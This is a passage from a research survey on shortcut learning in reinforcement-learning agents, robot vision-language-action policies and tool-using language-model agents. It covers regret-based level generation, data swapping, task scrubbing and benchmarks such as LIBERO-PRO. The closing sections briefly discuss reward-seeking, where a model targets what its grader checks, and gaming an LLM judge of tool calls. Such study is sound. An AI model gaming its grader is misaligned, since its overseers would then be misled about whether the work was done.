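Here π is the policy, Λ is a distribution of levels, V is the expected return, and the maximum is over all policies π′. *Minimax expected regret* training looks for the policy with the smallest worst-case regret, where an adversary chooses the distribution of levels that maximizes the policy's regret. For the corner-going agent, the adversary would choose only levels where the box is not in the corner.

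The second theorem says that a policy close to this optimum cannot do badly after any change of levels within the available set. The argument has three steps:

1. If a policy can observe the whole level, there is some policy that acts optimally in every level. Its regret is zero everywhere, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero.
2. If training gets within ε of this optimum, the resulting policy has a regret of at most ε on any distribution the adversary could choose.
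3. The test levels form one of those distributions, so the policy's average return on them is within ε of the best possible.

With an ε of 0.01, this rules out the corner-going agent, regardless of the share of distinguishing levels in the original training set. If the adversary only gets within η of the worst distribution, the bound becomes ε + η. Conversely, a policy within ε of the best return on every possible distribution must be within ε of the minimax optimum.

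The guarantee covers only levels that the adversary can choose. If the generator can only put the box in the corner, the adversary cannot choose a level where the box is elsewhere. The guarantee is also weaker if the agent cannot see the whole level. Suppose that in some levels the box is hidden in one of two corners, and the agent has time to visit only one. No policy can guarantee success, so even the best one has a worst-case regret of one half. The agent then has no incentive to reduce its regret below one half in other levels.

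An adversary that picks the levels where the agent earns least can choose impossible ones, such as a level where the cheese is unreachable. Every policy has a return of zero on that level, and therefore a regret of zero, so a regret-based adversary gains nothing by picking it.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried the simpler version in the corner maze. For most training mixtures, about 80% of the levels that the adversary stored were unsolvable, compared with about 18% of the ordinary levels with cheese in the corner. The agents didn't learn to solve even ordinary mazes.

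### Searching for the levels that matter

In practice, the adversary is a program that stores levels where the agent seems to have high regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared domain randomization with two such methods. *Robust prioritized level replay* repeatedly generates new levels, estimates the agent's regret in each, keeps the 4,096 with the highest estimates, and trains the agent only on those. *ACCEL* does the same but also makes small changes to stored levels, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting position, and keeps the versions with high regret.

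Both methods require the best possible return in each level. The researchers tried solving each level exactly with a graph algorithm, which is feasible in a small maze but rarely elsewhere. They also tried using the highest return that training had produced in that level.

In the corner maze, every regret-based method avoided the shortcut when 1% of generated levels were distinguishing, and some did so with fewer. ACCEL with exact solutions was the most reliable, avoiding the shortcut in all three tasks even at 0.001%. Judging by the training settings, a run of domain randomization in the corner maze uses about 1.6 million levels, so only about 16 would be distinguishing at that share. ACCEL can store the few it finds and make many similar ones.

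The estimated regret worked less well, especially in Keys and Chests, where ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than domain randomization. This is probably because an agent rarely does well by chance in a level with few chests. Suppose it could open three chests but has never opened more than one. If it still opens one, its estimated regret is zero, although its true regret is about two chests. The adversary then discards the level as if the agent had mastered it.

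When no training level was distinguishing, the versions of ACCEL in the main comparison could not help, because their edits never moved the cheese. A version that could move the cheese avoided the shortcut even then, but someone still had to add the cheese's position to the things ACCEL could change.

Some of the agents in the corner maze also had blind spots, positions where they failed to collect the cheese although they succeeded elsewhere. Runs with the regret-based methods also took longer, about 80 minutes instead of 40 in either cheese maze and 110 instead of 60 in Keys and Chests.

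### Swapping values in the training data

A developer may not be able to generate levels that break the link, or may not know which link to break. Ding and colleagues designed a method, RSC-SAC, that alters the agent's recorded experience instead. It builds on SAC, the algorithm behind the standard agents in their driving and robot-arm tasks, and works as follows:

1. Take a batch of recorded steps and select a fixed share of them to alter.
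2. For each selected step, choose one feature of the state at random, such as brightness.
3. Find another step in the batch that differs as much as possible in this feature and as little as possible in the others. Copy its value for the chosen feature.
4. Use a learned model to predict the next state and reward that would follow from the altered state.
5. Train the policy on a mixture of real and altered steps.

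If the agent has only seen heavy traffic by day, copying the brightness of an evening step into a daytime step with heavy traffic produces an example of heavy traffic in the evening. The model that predicts what happens next could have learned the same spurious correlations as the agent. To discourage this, the training procedure penalises the model for each connection it uses between inputs and outputs.

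The next table shows how well this worked when the researchers broke the link. As before, 1.00 is the standard SAC agent's score without the shift. The middle column gives the range for six other methods meant to make agents more robust.

| Task | SAC, shifted | Six other methods, shifted | RSC-SAC, shifted | RSC-SAC, not shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing | 0.81 | 0.22 to 0.83 | 1.04 | 0.96 |
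| CarType | 0.63 | 0.23 to 0.77 | 1.03 | 0.96 |
| Lift | 0.58 | 0.12 to 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Brightness | 0.56 | 0.47 to 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Stack | 0.26 | 0.03 to 0.33 | 0.77 | 1.04 |
| Wipe | 0.16 | 0.01 to 0.29 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Behavior | 0.13 | 0.13 to 0.16 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Door | 0.08 | 0.01 to 0.28 | 0.61 | 0.98 |

RSC-SAC did best in every task, and its scores without the shift stayed close to those of SAC. The other methods often did worse than SAC, which had no protection. In Lift, for example, an agent trained with random noise added to its observations scored 0.92 without the shift but only 0.31 with it, while SAC went from 1.00 to 0.58. Training with noise prepares an agent for small errors in its observations, but not for a red cube where it has only seen a green one.

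RSC-SAC also protected against only some changes. In Lift, it scored 0.94 with small random noise, compared with SAC's 0.77. With noise ten times as large, it scored 0.44 and SAC scored 0.46.

Ding and colleagues also tested whether the penalty on connections alone could explain the results. They added a similar penalty to an ordinary SAC agent, and it helped when the cue was irrelevant to the task but not when both linked features mattered. Removing the prediction model from RSC-SAC lowered its score in Behavior from 1.02 to 0.41.

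The share of altered data can't be too small or too large. Altering 1% gave no protection. Between 20% and 70%, the agent did well both with and without the shift, although more alteration gradually lowered its score in the original task. Above 80%, its performance dropped sharply in both versions. Ding and colleagues attribute this to the policy becoming too conservative.

Swapping values can also break real causal links. The position of a robot's hand depends on the angles of its joints, so changing one angle without moving the hand produces a state the arm can't be in. The method doesn't distinguish spurious links from causal ones, so some of its altered data will contain such errors. RSC-SAC also learned more slowly than SAC, and the researchers tested it only on states that were short lists of numbers. In a camera image, no single number represents the traffic, so there is no simple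 value to swap.

### Separating features inside the network

Dunion and colleagues' method aims to make the agent's network store an object's colour and shape separately in its *representation*, the list of numbers into which the network compresses each image before choosing an action. If one of these numbers mixes colour with shape, a new colour can make the agent respond as if the shape had changed.

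Earlier methods did this by requiring the numbers in the representation to be statistically independent. That fails when the features are correlated in training. In the experiments with two bodies and two colours, the colour matched the body 95% of the time, so knowing the colour removed about 71% of the uncertainty about the body. A network that accurately stored body and colour as two separate numbers would therefore violate the independence requirement.

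Dunion and colleagues require only *conditional* independence. Given the previous value of one number and the agent's previous action, the other numbers should provide no further information about its current value. The body stays the same throughout an episode. Once the network knows which body it saw a moment ago, the colour adds nothing, so it can store the two separately without breaking the rule. The quantity that the method tries to reduce to zero is the *conditional mutual information*,

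I(X; Y | Z),

which measures how much Y reveals about X to someone who already knows Z.

To reduce it, the researchers train a second network to distinguish real representations from shuffled ones. A shuffled representation keeps one number and takes the rest from another moment with a similar history. The main network learns to produce representations that the second network can't distinguish from their shuffled versions. In theory, the rule should take into account everything since the start of the episode, but the researchers used only the previous step because longer histories slowed learning.

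They added this method to SVEA, an algorithm that alters images during training to make agents more robust. They tested it on four simulated control tasks, with five training runs each. Immediately after the link between body and colour changed, agents trained with the method earned 77% more return on average than agents trained with SVEA alone. These agents also did better before the change, probably because they learned to handle the rare combinations.

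The method increased running time by 67% on average. It also needs tuning, because giving the new objective too little or too much weight lowered performance. The tests covered only links between colour and an object's physical properties. A video playing in the background might create correlations that last over many steps, and using one previous step may not be enough to handle them.

### Asking a person which goal is right

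An agent cannot tell from the training levels which goal its designers intended, so Armstrong and colleagues developed ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), a method for asking a person. After training in ordinary CoinRun levels, their agent explored 50 levels with randomly placed coins, without receiving any reward information, and recorded the first 50 steps of each.

ACE then produced two reward functions that fit the original training data, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for reaching the coin. A person could choose between them by comparing two images, each showing a success under one of the functions. The agent then trained for another 100,000 steps in levels with randomly placed coins, with the chosen function as its reward. The researchers also trained a "prudent" version on the average of the two functions, which didn't require a person to choose.

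Each agent was tested on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. The last column gives a rough estimate, calculated as before, of how often each agent seeks the coin.

| Agent | Got the coin | Estimated share of levels where it sought the coin |
|---|---|---|
| Random movement to the right | 55.50% | 0% |
| Standard agent | 59.13% | 8% |
| Prudent ACE | 65.42% | 22% |
| ACE with a person's choice | 71.70% | 36% |

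ACE's agent sometimes turned back for a coin in a level where the standard agent kept jumping against the final wall. This is better evidence than the score alone, because an agent that had only learned to go right would be unlikely to turn back. But ACE's agent still failed to get the coin in 28% of levels.

The comparison favours ACE because its agent trained in levels with randomly placed coins and the standard agent did not. A fairer control would be an agent trained for the same 100,000 extra steps with the reward for going right. ACE also needs examples from levels where the two goals require different behaviour, and one of its candidate goals must be correct. Armstrong and colleagues tested it on only one kind of change in one game. The algorithm is proprietary to their company, so outsiders can't easily check how it would do elsewhere.

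### Why the retest needs new cues

Suppose the developers retrain the corner-going agent in mazes where the box can be in any of the four corners. They repeat the original test with the box in the bottom left, and the agent finds it every time. It might have learned to look for the box or to visit each corner in turn. The original test can't distinguish between these, because the agent has now been trained with the box in that corner too. The developers could find out which it learned by putting the box in the middle of the maze.

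The same can happen with colours. An agent retrained on blue, grey and white floors may have learned to ignore those three colours and still react to a red one. The evaluator should therefore set some positions and colours aside before retraining starts.

In a retest of this kind, Dunion and colleagues trained their agents on blue and green bodies, then tested them on 216 other colours in the task where the agent swings up a pole on a cart.

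| | Standard agent | With the added method |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all colours | 220 | 692 |
| Best colour | 589 | 834 |
| Worst colour | 166 | 379 |

The method helped with colours that neither agent had trained on, so it did more than teach the agent to handle swaps between blue and green. But the return with the worst colour was little more than half the average. A retest with one or two new colours could easily have missed this.

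The evaluator should also keep variation in a different kind of cue out of retraining and save it for the test. If retraining varied only the box's position, the agent may have switched to relying on the colour of the nearest wall, and testing new positions would not reveal this if the wall colour still indicated where the box was. Shah and colleagues point out that anticipating every relevant kind of variation is difficult because so many features stay fixed throughout training. Their example is an assistant trained before the pandemic, when nobody preparing its training data would have thought to include one. It learned to book restaurant tables for a user's meetings, and it keeps doing so during the pandemic, when the user would rather talk by video.

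A held-out cue can be used to test the agent only once. If the agent fails with a red floor and the developers add red floors to the next round of training, the next test needs another colour. It also needs new levels if the developers choose the best of several retrained agents, because that agent's score on the levels used to choose it will be partly due to chance.

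## Robot policies trained on fixed object layouts

Many recent robot policies are *vision-language-action models* (VLAs), large neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Most learn by imitation, which means they are trained to reproduce the movements in recorded demonstrations, without a reward.

Moving an object tests these policies just as it tests a game-playing agent, but a failure can have a different cause. A policy trained only by imitation gets no practice at recovering from its own mistakes. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) note in *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* that small errors can accumulate and take the robot into situations unlike its demonstrations. A robot that misses a moved bowl may have gone to the bowl's old position, or it may have aimed for the right place and drifted off course.

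### Fifty demonstrations in nearly one layout

LIBERO is a widely used simulation benchmark in which a robot arm does household tasks, such as putting a bowl on a stove. Researchers usually report results on four suites of ten tasks each, called Spatial, Object, Goal and Long. Each task comes with 50 human demonstrations in almost the same layout (Singh and Kanjilal, 2026, *RageVLA*). The standard test repeats the training tasks and shifts the objects so little that the difference is imperceptible, according to *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025). A policy that reaches for where the bowl usually stands can therefore do about as well as one that looks for the bowl.

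Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, describe the problem in terms of conditional entropy, H(T | x), the uncertainty that remains about the task T once one knows x. In LIBERO's training data,

H(T | instruction) ≈ 0 and H(T | scene) ≈ 0,

except in the Goal suite, where all ten tasks share a scene. The instruction should identify the task. But because the objects barely move, it also identifies the movement, so the policy can learn one movement per instruction. Outside the Goal suite, it could even choose the movement from the scene alone. When Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, gave a policy called OpenVLA-OFT blank instructions, its success in the Object suite hardly changed.

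Like extra CoinRun levels with the coin at the end, extra demonstrations of the same kind help little. Chen and colleagues trained policies on 25% to 100% of the original data. With swapped objects or changed tasks, success was always at least 34 percentage points below the standard score.

### Moving the objects

Zhou and colleagues built LIBERO-PRO, a benchmark that changes the appearance of the objects, their positions, the wording of the instruction, the task itself or the surroundings. They tested three vision-language-action models (OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5) that had scored above 90% on the standard LIBERO tasks. When objects swapped places, OpenVLA and π0 failed almost completely. The highest success rate was 38%, for π0.5 in the Goal suite.

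Some of their other tests are harder to interpret. A policy told to pick up the salad dressing reached for a can of soup that had replaced it, and grasped at the air when nothing was there. It also made nearly the same movements when the instruction was gibberish. But no action is correct when the target is missing, and a policy given a meaningless instruction has only the scene to go by. The swaps are better evidence because the right object is still on the table and the instruction still makes sense.

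Singh and Kanjilal measured how far an object can move before a policy fails. They compared π0.5 with their own system, RageVLA, which they had trained on randomly rearranged layouts. In the Object suite, they shifted the target object along one axis of the table and ran 200 episodes at each distance.

| Shift | π0.5 | RageVLA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 96.5% |
| 7 cm | 91% | 98% |
| 14 cm | 59.5% | 88% |
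| 21 cm | 39.5% | 90.5% |
| 28 cm | 10.5% | 86.5% |
| 35 cm | 0% | 44.5% |

The last row overstates the difficulty for RageVLA, because the object was out of the arm's reach in five of the ten tasks. In the other five tasks, RageVLA succeeded 83% of the time and π0.5 still never succeeded.

### The wrong object, competently grasped

The 91% success rate after a 7 cm shift shows that π0.5 does more than replay fixed coordinates. To examine what it does when it fails, Chen and colleagues ran 381 episodes with changed positions, targets or wording, and compared the robot's behaviour with the demonstrations. In 69% of episodes, it followed behaviour from the original task, another demonstrated task or a mixture. In 27%, it did what the changed task required or came close. In the remaining 4%, it made no coherent movement.

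Some of the changes were so mild that the familiar behaviour could still be correct. Excluding those cases, the share of episodes with familiar behaviour rises to 87% of 291. If the policy had merely drifted off course, its behaviour would more often have been incoherent, so a shortcut is the better explanation for most of these failures.

In nine of the episodes, the experimenters swapped two objects, then shifted the one now in the target's usual place. Each time, the robot tracked the shifted object instead of the one named in the instruction. This shows that the robot chose an object based on the target's usual position and used its cameras to guide its hand.

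Each object's weight is also fixed in LIBERO. Xu (2026), in *Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle*, made containers heavier, as if full, and signalled the change in the instruction or the image. Most of the six VLAs lifted them much as before, and success rates fell. This may reflect a lack of practice rather than a shortcut, since the demonstrations gave the policies no reason to learn a different way of lifting.

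### Averages that include unchanged layouts

LIBERO-PRO ranks policies by their average score over all its changes, which inflates the score of a policy that replays movements. Repainting a bowl or rewording an instruction leaves the old movement correct. Across the four suites, changes to appearance, wording, position and task make 16 tests. A policy that replayed its training movements perfectly could score 100% on the eight appearance and wording tests and 0% on the eight position and task tests, for an average of 50%.

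OpenVLA comes close to this pattern. The table uses results collected by Singh and Kanjilal and by Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), whose paper *Grounded Action Model* describes a system called GAM.

| Policy | Average of 16 tests | Appearance and wording | Position and task |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 48% | 95% | 0% |
| π0 | 45% | 90% | 0% |
| π0.5 | 53% | 96% | 11% |
| GAM | 61% | 85% | 37% |
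| RageVLA | 69% | 83% | 55% |

GAM's average is only eight points higher than π0.5's, but GAM succeeds more than three times as often in the tests where the movement learned in training is wrong.

*Beyond Which* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 62.2% for W³H-VLA, a newer policy that scores 98.9% on standard LIBERO. To reach 62.2%, the policy would have to average about 24% across position and task if it were perfect on appearance and wording, or about 28% if it matched π0.5's 96% on those two. The overall average doesn't show its separate scores for moved objects and changed tasks.

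Scores on changed tasks can also be too low because the policy receives the wrong instruction. Singh and Kanjilal found that common evaluation programs take the instruction from a file name, which stays the same when the task changes. A policy that follows this old instruction is marked wrong. π0.5 scores 1% on changed tasks in the official ranking, but it scored 26% in a re-evaluation with the correct instructions. The position tests don't have this problem because the instruction is supposed to stay the same.

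### Separating objects from places

GAM was trained on the ordinary LIBERO demonstrations, which have fixed layouts. A separate pretrained network finds the objects named in the instruction and passes their images and 3D positions to the policy. When objects were moved, GAM succeeded 60% of the time in the Spatial suite and 47% in the Object suite, but only 19% in Goal and 5% in Long. Giving a policy the correct object positions can therefore help even without varied demonstrations, but it doesn't solve every task.

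RageVLA also receives a list of objects and their positions, but in its training data those objects appear almost anywhere within reach. When objects were moved, it did better than GAM in three suites and slightly worse in Spatial. The two systems differ in many other ways, and Singh and Kanjilal did not measure how much of the benefit came from the varied layouts.

RageVLA was tested with the positions on its input list shuffled and the camera images unchanged. Its success rate in the original layouts fell from 96.5% to 21.5%. A memorised movement would still have worked in those layouts, so RageVLA was relying heavily on the list.

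Chen and colleagues kept the policy's design and changed its training data. They added demonstrations in mirror-image scenes, where the same instruction required a different movement, and trained the policy on each demonstration together with its counterpart. This raised π0.5's average success with swapped objects from 36% to 59%. On a real robot arm, success at new positions rose from 3 out of 40 attempts to 35 out of 40, with 400 demonstrations in each case.

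The first attempt in the Object suite, mirroring the scenes front to back, lowered the policy's success on the standard tasks from 94% to 24%. The mirroring left the main landmarks in similar parts of the image, so the policy had to make different movements in scenes it could hardly tell apart. Adding a left-right mirror or a shift made the scenes easier to distinguish and restored the policy's performance.

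### Swapping the camera viewpoints

A policy can also use the camera angle to decide what to do. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, trace this risk to how developers assemble large robot datasets. Each part usually comes from a separate project with its own cameras, rooms and tasks, so the view can indicate which tasks are likely. In one example, three policies told to put a spoon on a towel instead picked up a Coke can, a task from a different part of the training data.

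They measure the link between task-relevant factors u, such as object positions, and irrelevant factors v, such as viewpoints. For two equally large parts that share no values of either factor, the normalized mutual information is

Ī(u, v) = 4 / (C + 4),

where C is the total entropy, in bits, of both factors within both parts. If each part has one position and one viewpoint, C is 0 and the link is 1. With eight equally likely positions and eight viewpoints in each part, C is 12 and the link falls to 0.25. But the viewpoint still reveals which part a scene comes from every time. A policy could still use it to choose between the two sets of tasks, unless some viewpoints appear in both parts.

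In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) used a test developed by Xing and colleagues. They trained policies on two tasks from LIBERO's Spatial suite, each always seen from its own viewpoint, then swapped the viewpoints for the test. A policy that followed the instruction would go to the correct bowl, while one that followed the viewpoint would go to the other task's bowl. They counted an episode as a shortcut if the gripper was nearer the wrong bowl when it first closed.

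When the viewpoints differed most, the shortcut rate was 100% for π0.5 and MiniVLA, 99% for π0 and 0% for SmolVLA. Replacing SmolVLA's pretrained vision-language network with an earlier version raised its rate to 45%. All the policies learned from the same demonstrations, so the data alone did not determine whether they took the shortcut.

SmolVLA had a low shortcut rate but was still unreliable. It completed only 10% of the tasks with swapped viewpoints, compared with 62% with familiar viewpoints. Most of its failures fell into the "neither" category, which is why the shortcut rate should be reported with a success rate.

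The same kind of swap can reveal whether a policy has tied a skill to a particular object. In *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues (2026) trained policies to make a real robot rotate a carrot and move a banana backwards, then tested them on rotating the banana. π0.5 and another VLA, OTTER, were almost perfect on the familiar pairs of skill and object but failed to transfer the skills. The researchers' own policy, which processes the object's location and the skill separately, transferred them reliably.

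### A warning sign inside the network

Gerigk and colleagues also looked for a way to predict the shortcut without running the robot. They took the network's internal numbers, h, from the last layer before it produces a movement. For each swapped pair x, they compared h with two averages from familiar pairs, c_task for the pair with the same instruction and c_cue for the pair with the same viewpoint. The *action margin* is

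m(x) = (‖h(x) − c_task‖ − ‖h(x) − c_cue‖) / ‖c_task − c_cue‖,

where ‖·‖ is the distance between two lists of numbers. The margin is 1 if h is exactly the same as c_cue, −1 if it is the same as c_task, and 0 if it is equally far from both. A positive margin is a sign that the policy is about to follow the viewpoint.

The researchers calculated the margin from the first image of each episode, for seven policies at three levels of viewpoint difference. Across these 21 cases, the margin closely tracked the shortcut rate, with a Kendall's tau of 0.83 (a tau of 1 means two rankings match completely). Ignoring ties, this means the two measures put about nine in ten pairs of cases in the same order.

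The margin could save time when choosing between policies, but the evaluator must already know the cue and have images that show it. It has not yet replaced a behavioural test, because the 21 cases come from only seven kinds of policy and one pair of tasks.

Blocking parts of the network suggested why the policies differ. In the early layers, the image shifted the planned movement towards the task usually paired with that viewpoint. In SmolVLA, later layers used the instruction to correct this shift, but in policies that took the shortcut, the correction was weak or in the wrong direction.

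### Task scrubbing

To make the instruction more influential, Gerigk and colleagues developed *task scrubbing*. During training, a small additional network tries to identify the task from the policy's visual features, and the policy's visual part learns to make this harder. The total training loss is

L = L_action + w L_task,

where L_action measures errors in the predicted movements, L_task measures errors in identifying the task, and w sets the strength of the scrubbing. The additional network learns to reduce L_task. A step called *gradient reversal* flips the sign of the corresponding update to the visual part, which therefore learns to increase it.

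The table shows the averages over three training runs for the largest viewpoint difference. Each cell gives the result without scrubbing, then with it.

| Policy | Success, familiar viewpoint | Success, swapped viewpoint | Shortcut rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 62%, 74% | 10%, 73% | 0%, 0% |
| SmolVLA, earlier vision-language network | 37%, 66% | 4%, 64% | 45%, 0% |
| MiniVLA | 50%, 44% | 0%, 26% | 100%, 0% |
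| π0 | 70%, 69% | 0%, 48% | 99%, 0% |
| π0.5 | 66%, 45% | 0%, 28% | 100%, 28% |

The average for π0.5 doesn't show how much its training runs differed. Scrubbing worked in two of them, but the third still had a shortcut rate of about 90%.

Scrubbing also helped with other cues. In a second simulator, where the background colour was correlated with the task, scrubbing cut π0's shortcut rate from 100% to 0% and raised its success rate with swapped backgrounds from 0% to 62%. On a real robot, the colour of a cup and a towel in the background together indicated where to put the cup. The version of SmolVLA with the earlier network followed these cues in every swapped episode without scrubbing and in none with it. However, the researchers trained only one policy for each condition.

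After training with scrubbing, a simple classifier could still identify the task from the visual features, so the method does not erase the cue. Gerigk and colleagues think scrubbing works because these features keep changing during training, which makes the instruction a more reliable way to identify the task.

The researchers chose w partly by how it affected success and shortcuts in swapped episodes. Developers who don't know the cue cannot choose w this way, and the researchers have not yet found a reliable way to choose it from familiar episodes alone. They also tested only pairs of tasks, so scrubbing might work less well in a policy that has to learn many tasks.

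### Does reinforcement learning help?

Reinforcement learning trains a robot policy through practice, with a reward for completing the task. This could teach it to recover from small errors. But if the objects are in the same layout every time, a policy that moves to memorized positions instead of locating the objects still earns full reward.

Results from LIBERO-Plus fit this reasoning. Fei and colleagues tested OpenVLA-OFT, which learned by imitation, and RIPT-VLA, which adds reinforcement learning. They scored 97.1% and 97.5% on the standard tasks, but fell to 77.1% and 76.5% when the experimenters changed the layout. In the final version of the benchmark, both scored 74.2%. The test compared two finished systems rather than one policy before and after reinforcement learning, so other differences between them could have hidden a small effect of reinforcement learning.

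The layout scores also include episodes where the experimenters only added unrelated objects. Adding objects barely affected RIPT-VLA, while moving the target lowered its score much more. LIBERO-Plus preserves the target's important relations to other objects, so its changes can be milder than LIBERO-PRO's swaps. π0.5 scored 87% on LIBERO-Plus layouts but only 21% on the swaps.

Liu and colleagues trained OpenVLA to pick up an object and put it in a container, using either imitation or PPO, and varied the tables, objects and positions during training. PPO did substantially better than imitation in tests with new starting positions or with an object that moved partway through the task. It did moderately better with new objects and instructions, and the two methods did about equally well with new textures and backgrounds.

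Because the object positions varied in training, a policy could not succeed by always reaching for the same place. The experiment therefore shows that reinforcement learning can make a policy better at handling moved objects, but not that it can remove a shortcut learned from a fixed layout.

Reinforcement learning can also improve the system that directs a robot policy. *AgenticRoboRL* (2026) describes training a language model as a planner and testing it on LIBERO-PRO's swaps and changed tasks. Imitating a stronger planner raised its success rate from 18.1% to 65.1%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 71.0%. Over the same 800 episodes, the final planner succeeded in 121 where the imitation-trained planner had failed, and failed in 74 where the imitation-trained planner had succeeded. The paired formula gives a 95% interval of about 2.5 to 9.3 percentage points for the gain from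 reinforcement learning. Most of the total improvement came from imitation, and it reflects better decisions by the planner rather than less reliance on position by the robot policy.

A cleaner experiment would give two copies of one imitation-trained policy the same amount of reinforcement learning, one in the original layout and the other with the objects in varied places. Testing both in unfamiliar layouts and recording which object the robot reaches for would separate the effect of the training method from the effect of varying the positions.

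## Language-model agents trained by reinforcement learning

A language-model agent reads text and writes text, including calls to tools such as a web search or a program that runs code. To test such an agent for shortcuts, an evaluator changes words in the prompt instead of moving a box. The evaluator still plants a cue in training, breaks its link to the task, and compares what the agent does with and without the cue.

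### Tags that trigger web searches

The experiments in *Spurious Tool Use* follow this plan with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open language model that the researchers gave access to web search and Python:

1. Take 500 factual questions, which usually benefit from a web search, and 500 mathematics questions, which usually benefit from Python.
2. Add a cue to every question of one kind and leave the other kind unchanged.
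3. Train the model for 30 steps with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several attempts at the same question (eight in this case) and makes the better ones more likely. A correct final answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0.
4. Give the trained agent test questions with and without the cue, and compare how often it calls a tool that those questions do not need.

Three of the cues suggest searching: a line that looks like a web index entry, the tag "REFERENCE", and an instruction to put the final answer between answer tags, a format common in systems that look up documents. The other three suggest code, and include the first line of a Python script and the header of a programming notebook cell. Each cue had its own training run. The question usually shows which tool would help, so an agent can ignore the cue without losing reward.

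The table shows how often agents searched the web on mathematics questions after training in which the factual questions carried a search-like cue. The mathematics questions used in training came from DeepMath. GSM8K is a set of school-level word problems that the agents had not trained on.

| Cue | DeepMath, with cue | DeepMath, without | GSM8K, with cue | GSM8K, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web-index line | 22.6% | 2.7% | 40.1% | 0.9% |
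| "REFERENCE" tag | 9.5% | 1.8% | 21.3% | 1.2% |
| Answer tags | 23.4% | 1.7% | 9.5% | 0.0% |

The web-index line had the largest effect, raising the search rate on GSM8K by 39.2 percentage points. It raised the rate by only 0.1 points before training, and by 1.4 points in a control agent trained without any cue. The agent therefore learned the link between the line and searching from its training, even though the line's wording already suggested a search.

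Code-like cues on the mathematics questions had little effect. When the researchers added them to factual test questions, the rate of Python calls changed by −0.3 to +5.2 points. The largest increase came from adding the first line of a Python script, but it is weak evidence of a shortcut because the same line raised the control agent's rate by 4.1 points.

### Swapping the tags

Over the 30 training steps, the agent's accuracy on factual validation questions rose from about 45% to 75%, while its accuracy on mathematics stayed between 45% and 50%. The researchers suspected that a cue becomes linked to a tool only if the agent has learned to use that tool well. But the code-like cues might also have been too weak to suggest Python.

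To separate these explanations, they swapped the cues, putting the code-like ones on factual questions and the search-like ones on mathematics questions. The original and swapped runs together form a crossed design. The table shows the range of cue effects, in percentage points, on calls to the tool paired with the cue in training.

| Questions with the cue in training | Cue fits the tool | Cue fits the other tool |
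|---|---|---|
| Factual (accuracy improved) | 7.7 to 39.2 | 0.0 to 3.5 |
| Mathematics (accuracy stayed flat) | −0.3 to 5.2 | −1.2 to 2.2 |

A clear shortcut appeared only when the agent had improved at the task and the cue's meaning fitted the tool. The researchers conclude that being able to do the task makes the shortcut possible and that a fitting cue strengthens it.

The table supports the second half of this conclusion better than the first. The columns compare cues on the same task, but the rows differ in both competence and tool, since one involves searching and the other involves Python. A more convincing test would hold the tool constant and vary how well the agent has learned to use it, for example by training it on easier mathematics questions where Python makes a difference.

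The result could also depend on whether using a tool increases reward during training, rather than on the agent's competence with it. GRPO provides no learning signal from a question if all eight attempts earn the same reward. If attempts with Python rarely did better than attempts without it, training would have done little to strengthen Python calls, with or without a cue. Testing an agent that could already use Python perfectly before training would help distinguish these explanations. The agent would be competent, but further training might reinforce its Python calls too little for a shortcut to form.

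All the runs used the same 7-billion-parameter model, and each condition had only one random seed. An effect of 39 points is unlikely to be noise when the control effects are so small, but the ranking of the cues is less certain. The web-index line had about four times the effect of the answer tags on GSM8K, but a slightly smaller effect than the tags on DeepMath.

### Correct answers after needless searches

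The agent trained with the web-index line answered 83.0% of GSM8K questions correctly with the line and 84.4% without it. Because accuracy differed by only 1.4 points, someone who checked only the answers could easily miss the 39-point increase in searches.

The chance of a correct answer to a question x is

P(correct | x) = Σ π(T | x) P(correct | x, T), summed over the tools T,

where π(T | x) is the probability that the agent chooses tool T. Suppose an agent answers correctly 84% of the time whether or not it searches first. Its overall accuracy is then 84% at any search rate, so a reward for the final answer neither encourages nor discourages the search. In these experiments, the cue also never appeared on a mathematics question during training, so the agent had no chance to learn that the combination calls for something else.

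A needless search can lower accuracy. Accuracy on GSM8K was 81.6% with the answer tags and 93.4% without them. An evaluator would notice this drop but would still have to examine the tool calls to find out whether searching contributed to it.

### A penalty for needless tool calls

The researchers also trained agents with a *tool-necessity reward*. A second language model, GPT-5 Nano, judged each tool call from the question, the type of tool and what the agent had typed into it. The judge had to decide whether a competent model could have answered correctly without the tool. The total reward was

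r − 0.5k,

where r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and k is the number of calls that the judge considered unnecessary. A correct answer with one unnecessary search earns 0.5, and a correct answer with two earns nothing.

The penalty removed the shortcut almost completely. The effect of the three search-like cues on searches in mathematics questions fell to between 0.0 and 0.3 points. Accuracy on these questions ranged from 3.8 points below to 6.0 points above that of the control agents, so the penalty did not clearly harm accuracy.

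But the paper reports these agents' results only on mathematics questions, where the ideal number of searches is usually zero, so an agent that had stopped searching altogether would look just as good. Their search rate and accuracy on factual questions would show whether they had learned when to search or had learned to avoid searching regardless of the question.

A mistaken judge could cause the second outcome. Suppose a search raises the chance of a correct answer from 30% to 60%, but the judge always labels it unnecessary. After the penalty, searching earns an average reward of 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1, while guessing earns 0.3, so training would discourage a useful search.

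The judge is also a *grader*, a process that scores the model's output. A model could learn to make the tool calls this grader accepts without learning when a tool is useful.

### What the grader wants

Every task in this kind of training has a grader, which may be a set of software tests, a program that compares answers or another language model. A capable model may work out what the grader checks for and aim at that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this *reward-seeking* in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. To seek reward in this sense, the model must represent the grader in some way and act on what it believes the grader rewards. The paper compares this to the behavior of the CoinRun agent that ran right instead of seeking the coin.

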